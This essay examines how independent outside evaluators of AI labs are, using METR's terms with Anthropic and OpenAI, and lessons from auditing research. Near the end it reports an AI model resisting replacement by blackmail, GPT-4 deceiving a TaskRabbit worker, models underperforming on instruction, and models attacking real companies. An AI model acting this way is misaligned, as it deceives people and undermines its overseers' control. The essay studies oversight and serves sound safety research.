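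A pending job offer from a lab is more worrying than past employment there, because an evaluator hoping to join a lab can gain from pleasing it. A former employee has no such prospect and may have left on bad terms. But former employees may still hold shares in the lab and may find it hard to believe that old colleagues have been careless. No study has measured whether either group judges labs more favorably than evaluators without such ties.

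Ties to a lab's competitor can also push an evaluator towards harshness. Goodfire is one of the groups assessing OpenAI's safety work from inside the company, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, one of Goodfire's investors would benefit from an unfavourable report on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar it from doing the assessment. American heart doctors' associations are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

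### Gyges's case against METR, and the replies

The fullest argument that dependence disqualifies an evaluator concerns METR and Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, named METR as an example, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) include two about independence and two about power.

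Gyges considers METR's personal ties to lab staff the most serious problem. METR itself had written that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it had to meet the legal standard for financial auditors.

Gyges points out that tokens are the labs' main product, so an evaluator that refuses their cash but accepts their tokens is not independent. Gyges also traces an indirect link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient helped to fund the organisation from which METR emerged. Gyges thinks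 METR has mostly cut that tie, but METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects everyone understood the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also has no authority over Anthropic. Anthropic can send METR's evaluators home, which a bank cannot do to its regulator.

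METR's disclosures partly address the concern about personal ties to the labs. Readers can use them to discount METR's conclusions, and Gyges could quote the disclosures because METR had published them. But the ties remain, and readers can't know how much to discount the conclusions.

The reply on money is stronger. If the RAND grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of that total, and the shareholders Gyges worries about are two steps removed from METR. Losing the grant would hurt, but METR could carry on. Gyges's remark that METR's evaluators draw "non-profit salaries" is also doubtful, since METR advertises base pay competitive with that of top AI labs. That reduces the temptation to leave for a lab, though labs can also offer shares.

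METR's best defence is its published criticism of Anthropic, both before and after the company gave it far more access. In May 2026 it called a safety argument inadequate, and in November it suggested that models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both times, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. That may be correct, but an evaluator that felt free to criticise everything except the conclusion on which a release depends would produce the same pattern. The reviews are therefore better evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic than that its overall verdicts are reliable.

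Nobody has a good answer to the objection about authority, which Gyges ranks last, and METR doesn't dispute it. Years earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. Amodei, not METR, made the comparison with bank supervisors. This may be the most important of the four objections for negative verdicts, because even an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic and no free tokens would still need Anthropic's invitation.

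Another response is to make independence matter less by letting readers see the evidence behind a verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, warns that talk of auditing and verifying has run ahead of the science. Labs don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An outside verdict therefore rests heavily on judgement, which readers must take on trust unless they can see the evidence. In its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

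## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Anthropic could redact METR's evidence because METR had agreed to let it. An evaluator that wants to see a lab's private information has to accept conditions, which can cover its own report as well as the lab's secrets. An evaluator could therefore reach a negative verdict that the public never hears about.

### Five rights over a report

A lab can have any of five rights over an evaluator's report. From weakest to strongest, they are:

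1. Checking for secrets. The lab reads a draft and points out confidential details, but the evaluator decides what to do about them.
2. Redacting. The lab can remove particular passages, and the evaluator publishes the rest.
3. Approving the text. The evaluator cannot publish until the lab agrees to the wording, so the lab can also bargain over emphasis and tone.
4. Vetoing publication. The lab can refuse every version of the report.
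5. Withdrawing silently. The lab can leave the exercise and take its information with it, and the evaluator does not tell the public that the lab took part.

Silent withdrawal hides the most because readers don't know that anything is missing. After a veto, an evaluator might still be free to say that it had tested a model and could not publish the results, which many readers would take as a bad sign.

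It also matters whether the evaluator may tell readers that the lab has used one of these rights. If a redaction isn't marked, readers have no warning that they are seeing only part of the evidence.

### The terms METR has accepted

METR publishes more about its terms than most evaluators, and they varied a good deal during 2026.

| METR publication | What the lab could do | What happened | What METR told readers |
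|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently before approving any of it | Four labs stayed, and METR removed some supporting detail | Which redactions mattered, in METR's judgement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Approve the post, and block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | OpenAI approved the post | That OpenAI had these rights, and that METR's conclusions had not changed |
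| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic did neither | That Anthropic had these rights and had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Its main conclusions, and where redactions affected them |

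For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then chose which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. As a courtesy, METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication and made small corrections, but it did not need their approval. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. The public report therefore omits some interesting supporting details without saying so.

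A company could silently leave METR's study at any point before it approved the release of any non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. If one of the four had left after reading a harsh private report, METR would presumably have published a study of the other three, and nobody outside would have known why the fourth was absent.

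OpenAI had broader legal rights over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol than it used in practice. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's communications and legal staff would review the post to check for confidential information, not to approve its conclusions about safety. METR reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

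That legal right would be most powerful before a release, when advice to hold back a model is most useful. The model is not yet public then, so almost any finding about it depends on non-public information. After the release, METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But its main conclusion, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. If those scores were still private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the opposite conclusion.

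Anthropic had a full veto over the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. They made minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to its comments. METR (2026) had gone further in its May review on automated research by adding an appendix on the differences between the review's two versions.

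### The terms for METR's staff inside Anthropic

When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October 2026, it wrote that METR "will publish the results of its risk assessments". The company said it could not make all its safety information public, so it would show evaluators much more and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) likewise says that only sensitive information is exempt from free publication.

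METR described its terms with Anthropic at the top of the assessment it published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. Under these terms, METR can publish its own conclusion about how large a risk is even if Anthropic disagrees, but Anthropic decides whether a piece of evidence is too sensitive to print.

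A verdict on a model the public does not know about would be harder to classify. METR would regard it as a conclusion, but Anthropic might regard the model's existence and abilities as non-public information. If METR had no right to mention the model, it could warn only in general terms, which would not help anyone decide whether that model should be released.

The November assessment shows how much of the evidence a lab can remove under such terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence for METR's conclusions, and METR published a table of what it could and could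 not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

Anthropic did let through some information that was awkward for it. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research less than twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which METR had read, as less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". If Anthropic had used redaction only to protect its image, it would have removed that comparison.

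Redactions are a bigger obstacle to a negative verdict than to a favourable one. A lab has no reason to object if METR reports that a risk is low but cannot show its evidence, whereas it will probably dispute a report that a risk is unacceptable. METR will then have to defend its conclusion without the evidence that persuaded it, while the lab can publish whatever supports its side. An evaluator that expects such a dispute has reason to wait until public evidence alone can support its case, which may be too late to affect the model's release.

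### How private verdicts distort the public record

Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments, of which 20 are negative and 80 favourable. If three quarters of the negative ones stay private and all the favourable ones are published, the public sees 5 negative verdicts out of 85, or about 6%, when the real share is 20%.

A reader who knows only about the 85 published assessments cannot correct the figure. But if the evaluators had announced all 100 at the start, the reader would know that 15 were missing and could work out that between 5 and 20 of the 100 were negative. That range is wide, but it includes the right answer. The missing reports need not all be negative. A lab might keep a favourable report private because it describes an unannounced product.

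METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. The most restricted level covers details about models that the public does not know about, including when METR is evaluating one and which developer made it. Only the researchers directly involved have this information, and they refer to it by codename. This is sensible security, but it also means that outsiders cannot work out the total number of evaluations from METR's public list.

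The figure of three quarters is invented, and no published record shows a lab blocking a negative report. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 in its own system card, and it let METR publish a review in which METR judged one of Anthropic's safety arguments inadequate. These cases show that labs don't suppress all serious criticism, but we can't tell from them how much labs do suppress, because outsiders see only the criticism a lab allowed. These two criticisms were also fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, since neither was a negative verdict on a finished model.

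### How an unused veto can affect a draft

A lab's veto can influence what an evaluator writes even if the lab never uses it. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally important findings, and thinks that including one of them would give the lab a one in three chance of vetoing the whole report. Leaving that finding out loses one finding, while including it loses 3.3 on average. An evaluator that wants to inform the public as fully as possible will therefore leave it out.

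The calculation changes if the awkward finding matters much more than the others. With a one in three chance of a veto, the evaluator should keep it if it matters more than four and a half times as much as each of the other nine. But a lab is more likely to veto a more serious warning, and if the chance were 90%, the finding would have to matter more than 81 times as much. The threat of a veto can therefore keep serious warnings out of a report as well as moderate criticism. The evaluator might have other ways to raise the alarm, such as telling a government in private, but the public record would still look mild.

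It is hard to prove that evaluators soften their drafts in anticipation of a lab's veto. A lab may never have used its veto because it never would, or because its evaluators have never given it a reason to. A sentence left out of the first draft leaves no trace, and the evaluator may sincerely have come to think that it was too weak to include. METR's assurances about its reviews of GPT-5.6 Sol and of Anthropic's section on misalignment are useful, but they concern changes that METR made after the lab saw the text, so they cannot rule out that METR wrote a milder draft in the first place.

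The *Frontier Risk Report* is the closest thing to direct evidence that evaluators consider a lab's reaction when they write, even when the lab has no veto. No company had the right to approve the public report, yet METR held back some unflattering claims and comparisons, partly for the sake of its working relationships. Taking away a lab's veto would therefore remove only part of the pressure on evaluators. It would still be worth doing, even if the tone of most reports stayed the same, because the lab could no longer stop a finished report.

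### The case for letting labs review reports

Labs have good reasons to read an outside report before the public does. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. For instance, criminals could use a full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards to do the same. Other information is commercially sensitive, such as how the company trains its models and how much computing power it uses.

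Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. This is partly a safety argument, because if AI is speeding up research at Anthropic in a way that worries METR, publishing the method could spread the problem.

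Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A lab that reads about these incidents might reasonably share less with evaluators, or insist on knowing what they plan to publish.

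These are all reasons to remove details from a report, but poor reasons to block a verdict. Apollo's statement that it advised against deploying Claude Opus 4 contained nothing that a hacker or a rival could use. A right to redact therefore fits the labs' stated reasons fairly well, while a veto over the whole report is much broader than those reasons require.

Redaction is still open to abuse, because the same evidence, such as data showing that AI has greatly accelerated a company's research, can be both useful to rivals and embarrassing to the lab. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the company's motive for withholding it. A reviewer who has seen the redacted passages can help. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. No third party has done the same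 for redactions to METR's own reports.

METR accepts the labs' case. METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosures, and considered it valuable for them to be able to share technical details in confidence. It was also glad to try out evaluations without the friction of formal oversight. In return, METR tries to tell readers what rights the lab had and whether it used them. After the *Frontier Risk Report*, it called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. The report disclosed that companies could leave without public notice, in which case METR could not have told readers that they had left.

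## False alarms and misses: evidence from auditing

An evaluator can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a negative verdict on a model that is acceptably safe, and a miss is a favourable verdict, or no verdict, on a model that is unsafe. If a false alarm would hurt the evaluator much more than a miss would, the evaluator has reason to stay silent about models it suspects are unsafe, even if the lab has no control over what the evaluator publishes.

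### When a negative verdict pays

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a model is unsafe. A false alarm would cost it F, a miss would cost it M, and a correct judgement would cost it nothing. If it issues a negative verdict, it is wrong only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it doesn't, its expected cost is pM. The negative verdict is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

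p > F/(F + M)

| Whose costs | F | M | A negative verdict pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator that mainly fears false alarms | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| An evaluator that mainly fears misses | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A society facing a possible catastrophe | 1 | 99 | 1% |

If a model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the evaluator in the first row would say nothing. Society's expected loss is 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 if the evaluator stays silent and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if it issues a negative verdict.

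An AI evaluator could easily be in the first row. If it condemns a model and the lab releases it anyway, probably nothing visible will happen, because even an unsafe model may never cause a disaster. The evaluator will then look wrong, whether or not it was. If the lab heeds the verdict and holds the model back, nobody will learn what the model would have done. So the evaluator gets blamed for false alarms and seldom gets credit for correct warnings.

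A miss also does the evaluator little harm on average, for similar reasons. Suppose a public disgrace would do the evaluator 100 units of harm. If an unsafe model leads to a visible disaster one time in 20, and people then blame the evaluator one time in five, the average harm from a miss is 100 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1 unit. The lab would probably take most of the blame, and the disaster might come years later.

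An evaluator may also lose something by issuing any negative verdict, true or false, such as access to the lab's next model. If this loss is A, the expected loss from a negative verdict is A + (1 − p)F, so p has to exceed (F + A)/(F + M) before the evaluator does better to issue one. Even for the evaluator in the second row, an A of 4 raises this threshold from 10% to 50%. If A is larger than M, the evaluator does better to stay silent even when it is certain that the model is unsafe. A loss of this kind could explain why negative verdicts are almost absent, whereas a fear of false alarms alone would only make them less common.

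This calculation counts only the evaluator's own losses, and people who work on AI safety usually care about more than that. An evaluator that cared as much about harm to the public as about harm to itself would have an M close to society's. The calculation describes a pressure on evaluators, but we need evidence to tell whether they give in to it.

### How often auditors warn, and how often they are right

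Auditors make a similar choice thousands of times a year, and their clients' later bankruptcies show how accurate they were. US law requires every publicly traded company to hire an outside auditor to check its accounts. In a clean opinion, the auditor agrees that the accounts present the company's finances fairly and follow the accounting rules. In a qualified opinion, the auditor agrees but makes an exception, such as for records it could not examine. In an adverse opinion, which is very rare, the auditor concludes that the accounts do not present the company's finances fairly.

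An auditor gives a going-concern opinion when there is substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. It is usually added to an otherwise clean opinion, since a company can keep accurate accounts while running out of money. Going-concern opinions are a better test of an auditor's candour than qualified or adverse opinions, which auditors give when they object to the accounts themselves. A company that learns of such an objection can correct its accounts before anyone else sees them, and American regulators generally won't accept the accounts otherwise, but a shortage of cash is much harder to correct.

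In a 2013 review, *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*, Carson and colleagues reported that around half of the American companies that went bankrupt had received no going-concern warning from their auditors. Of all companies that did receive a warning, 80 to 90% survived the following year.

When failure is uncommon, we should expect auditors to miss many failures and also warn many companies that survive. Suppose 30 of 1,000 companies in financial trouble will fail within a year, and auditors warn 100 of the 1,000, including 15 of the 30. Half of the failures come without a warning, and 85% of the warned companies survive. The warnings are still informative, because 15% of the warned companies fail, compared with 1.7% of the others.

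An auditor who warned about a company that survived was not necessarily wrong either. The warning expresses doubt, and *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (2021), a later review, notes that professional standards do not hold auditors responsible for predicting what will happen to a client.

The survival rate suggests that auditors worry more about misses than false alarms. If at most 20% of warned companies fail, auditors must be willing to warn when they think the chance of failure is 20% or less. By the rule above, that implies they consider a miss at least four times as bad as a false alarm. This inference is rough because it assumes that auditors estimate the odds well and counts every survivor as a false alarm. Auditors may also simply be following their professional standards. Still, they issue these warnings even though the companies they warn are the ones that pay them.

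Unlike an AI evaluator, an auditor has to sign a report on every client every year. If the auditor leaves out a warning that a company might fail, and it does, investors can use the clean report against the auditor in court. An AI evaluator that doesn't say whether a lab should release a model has made no statement that anyone can later hold against it.

Stock analysts also had clients to please but were under less pressure to give bad news. In 2000, the main American share indexes fell by at least 6%, and the technology-heavy NASDAQ fell by at least 39%. Yet 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations were still to buy or hold, according to figures from a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, cited in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). Many of these analysts worked for investment banks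 that wanted business from the companies they rated.

### What a warning costs the auditor

*Costs associated with going-concern-modified audit opinions* (Carey, Geiger and O'Connell, 2008) provides the best direct evidence on F. It compares every Australian company that received its first going-concern warning between 1994 and 1997 with similar companies in financial trouble whose auditors gave a clean opinion. The warned companies were more likely to change auditors, and auditors who gave a warning lost proportionately more of their fees than those who didn't.

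The lost fees overstate the punishment for candour, because they include fees from clients that went out of business, which an auditor would have lost whatever it wrote. But the extra clients that switch auditors do so because of the warning, or at least the disagreement behind it, and the auditor loses their fees whether or not the warning proves right. That loss therefore behaves like A in the calculation above.

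Auditors also have reason to hesitate because a warning might cause the failure it predicts. A bank that reads the warning may call in its loans, and suppliers may start asking for cash in advance. If a company that would have survived then fails, the warning is recorded as correct even though it was a false alarm. Carey and colleagues looked for this effect and found no evidence that a warning made failure more likely. That may be because lenders to a struggling company often know about its troubles before the auditor's report comes out.

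When an AI evaluator's warning stops a dangerous release, the evaluator can't be proved right, because only the release could have done that. Auditors have the opposite problem, since a warning that brings down a company makes the auditor look right. An AI evaluator could issue five correct negative verdicts, see the lab act on all of them, and still be unable to show that any was correct.

A client can also look for an auditor who is less likely to warn. Earlier researchers had doubted that this works, because companies that changed auditors after a bad opinion usually got another bad one. In a 2000 study of British companies, Lennox argued that the new opinion should instead be compared with the one the company would have received if it had stayed. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of a warning from its present auditor and a 60% chance from a new one. Switching cuts the risk by a quarter,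 even though the company will probably still get a warning. Lennox estimated both probabilities for each company and concluded that companies did shop successfully for better opinions.

Researchers have since used the method in other countries. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that companies gained by changing audit firms but, unlike an earlier study in China, found no gain from changing partners within a firm. In the United States, research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012 suggests that they could still shop for opinions after the post-Enron reforms, according to Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*. The same research linked shopping to worse audits. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) points out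 that a company can also shop by keeping its present auditor, if that auditor is the lenient one, so an outsider who only counted changes of auditor would miss these cases.

Companies that shop for an audit opinion aren't always looking for leniency. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* covers American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2015. The successful shoppers tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms, and their reported earnings were more reliable than those of companies that didn't shop. Some of them may have been sound companies avoiding an auditor who warned too readily. A lab that prefers one AI evaluator to another could have an equally good reason, but nobody could tell whether it did without data on outcomes.

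### Lawsuits and the price of a miss

By 1999, the large accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than audits, such as consulting. In 2000, the SEC tried to ban firms from selling many of these services to their audit clients. After heavy lobbying, it settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

Researchers could then check whether auditors who earned more from a client gave fewer warnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between an auditor's tendency to issue going-concern opinions and its fees for other services, its audit fees or its total fees. The result held up under several other research designs. They thought the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation probably outweighed whatever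 an auditor could gain by being lenient with a client.

Not everyone has found the same. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors gave fewer going-concern warnings to distressed clients that paid them more for other services. That could be leniency, but the profession has long argued that such work teaches auditors more about the client, so they may have given fewer warnings because they were better informed. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non-audit fees and audit quality*, found that higher fees for other services went with fewer warnings around 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to reform auditing. In the same period, companies more often had to correct accounts they had already published, which is easier to explain by leniency than by better knowledge. The effect of these fees is still in dispute, but no one has found that they eliminate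 warnings.

If DeFond and colleagues are right about lawsuits, auditors should warn more when a miss becomes more expensive. Misses became more expensive in Australia after a series of corporate collapses between 2000 and 2002, as auditors faced more lawsuits, higher insurance costs and closer scrutiny from regulators and the press. Fargher and Jiang (2009), in *Changes in the audit environment and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions*, found that auditors became more likely to warn about companies in financial trouble. Slightly fewer companies failed without a warning, and more survived after receiving one. The extra caution disappeared after 2003.

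The rule predicts this effect, because when M rises, the auditor needs less evidence to issue a warning and so makes fewer misses and more false alarms. The effect also occurred without a change in who paid auditors. But the scandals changed several things at once, so we can't say how much of it came from lawsuits.

Governments can also lower M. Before 1995, investors in an American securities fraud case could try to recover their entire loss from the auditor, even if the auditor was only slightly at fault. If investors lost $500 million, the company was bankrupt and the auditor was 10% to blame, the auditor might have had to pay all $500 million. A 1995 law, which the accounting industry strongly supported, generally limited an auditor's liability to its share of the blame, in this case $50 million.

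AI evaluators have much less to fear from a miss than auditors do. An evaluator that missed a serious danger would certainly damage its reputation, but a lab's customers don't rely on its signature the way investors rely on an auditor's. An auditor who issues a clean report also vouches for something specific, so a failure is easier to prove. Critics of drug regulators, by contrast, say that officials fear a miss far more than a false alarm.

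### Auditors who come to agree with the client

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator privately thinks the model may be unsafe and has to decide whether to say so. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that auditors are more often biased without knowing it, through a process they call moral seduction. An auditor who wants the client to be right scrutinizes the evidence against the client more closely than the evidence for it, and ends up sincerely believing that the accounts are acceptable.

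This kind of bias changes p, the evaluator's estimate of how likely the model is to be unsafe, rather than the threshold for a negative verdict. Suppose an evaluator will issue a negative verdict if it thinks a model is more than 50% likely to be unsafe, and the evidence justifies 60%. If its hopes for the relationship lead it to read that evidence as 40%, it will sincerely issue a favourable verdict. A larger penalty for misses would help only if it made the evaluator read the evidence more carefully.

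Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) report three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

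That difference is modest, and when the auditors gave their own figures for what the accounts should show, the two groups did not differ significantly. But the auditors had good reason to be wary. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The study also involved no real client.

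The other two experiments used members of the public. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a fictional company. The advisers also gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. This gave them a reason to be accurate and no reason to take sides, but the sellers' advisers still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

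The way the advisers were paid made little difference to their bias. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them afterwards. Their private estimates were not significantly less biased under the fixed fee. In the last experiment all the advisers had a fixed fee, and they were biased again. They were also overconfident, as 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

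A $3 bonus gives little reason to think hard, and these advisers gave their estimates shortly after arguing for one side. AI evaluators have days or weeks, work with colleagues and publish their reasoning. But the fixed-fee result casts doubt on the idea that an evaluator can protect its judgement just by refusing a lab's money. An evaluator whose staff sit in a lab's offices and learn about its models from the people who build them may absorb the lab's point of view even if the lab pays it nothing.

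The last experiment is also somewhat reassuring for METR. Some advisers never met their client, some sat beside the client but exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with the client for a few minutes about their homes and hobbies. Working on a client's behalf was enough to bias the advisers' private estimates, and the social contact made no significant difference. METR has friends at the labs but doesn't work on the labs' behalf, so the experiments are stronger evidence of bias in evaluators that labs hire than in METR. However, a few minutes of small talk is a poor stand-in for years of friendship or a marriage.

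Moore and colleagues also suggest that auditors could become biased because people are more willing to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors mostly approve or reject figures that the client has prepared. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports work the same way. The experiment with professional auditors partly tested this. Half of them had to produce their own figures before seeing the client's, and this made no difference to how often they approved.

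Auditors can also come to accept bad accounts gradually. An auditor lets a doubtful practice pass one year, then finds it hard to object to something slightly worse the next year without admitting the earlier mistake. In one example, the auditor is helping to cover up the problem by the fourth year. One hypothesis is that Andersen came to accept Enron's accounts this way. An evaluator that has called each of a lab's last five models an acceptable step up from the one before could find it hard to object to the next one for the same reason, even if each step really was small.

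If bias is mostly unconscious, nobody will find a memo that proves it. At its hearings in 2000, the SEC looked for one audit that consulting fees had demonstrably corrupted, and the accounting firms replied that there was none. Moore and colleagues compare looking for such an audit to asking which smoker's cancer came from smoking.

Severe penalties may not help much, because they are distant and uncertain, while the client's displeasure is immediate. This is a reason to change who appoints the auditor, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Nelson, an accounting researcher, preferred to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They disagreed about whether to risk a false alarm,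 in this case an unnecessary reform, or a miss.

### The pressure to exaggerate

Many critics of AI evaluators have the opposite complaint, that evaluators make models look more dangerous than they are. An alarming result gets into the newspapers and may bring in donations. Mayne writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that some researchers openly favour "scary demos" to attract money and talent to the field.

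The most careful version of this criticism comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers had brought her up like a child and badly wanted her to succeed. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. Funding for the field dried up after Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs for food and tickling until he got them.

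The institute's researchers thought that work on scheming had similar faults: too many anecdotes, too few hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and exaggerated interpretation. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hires a worker through TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to operate the website because GPT-4 could not. The story, one of the most frightening about AI, comes from the first tests of GPT-4 by METR, an evaluator that has never advised against a release.

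The most serious point Summerfield and colleagues make is about control conditions. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This may show only that models follow instructions. Many tests for scheming, including Apollo's, give a model instructions that conflict with its developers' wishes. Summerfield's group suggests replacing the sinister story with a harmless one, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the original result came from contradictory instructions and had little to do with a wish to escape control.

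Summerfield and colleagues also wrote that papers on AI scheming mostly come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who worry about powerful AI and may therefore see danger too readily. Moore and colleagues found the same unconscious bias in auditors, but in the opposite direction. Summerfield and colleagues added that their criticisms don't apply to every paper, and that they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

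Some readers, including David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, went further than the institute had. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Sacks called the methodology flawed and "effectively designed to grab headlines". He opposed much AI regulation, so the criticism supported his position.

These researchers did not deny trying to produce shocking results. Aengus Lynch, the lead author of Anthropic's blackmail study, told Transformer that the team had closed off harmless options one by one. If the model planned to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying the executive was on a plane. Lynch wanted to educate people about the risks, and pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said they had made very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood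 Research, a safety nonprofit, objected to the institute lumping all the research together, since it had praised the control condition in his study. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the blackmail study, agreed that the field needs better experiments but thought fast, rough ones are still necessary because models change quickly.

The replies offer strong evidence that a model can behave badly, which a single example can prove, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that experiments often show what a model can do when prompted rather than what it tends to do. It turns to incidents outside the laboratory and still finds the behaviour worrying. The break-ins that labs disclosed in the summer of 2026 also make the earlier experiments harder to dismiss, since nobody had tried to make the models attack real companies.

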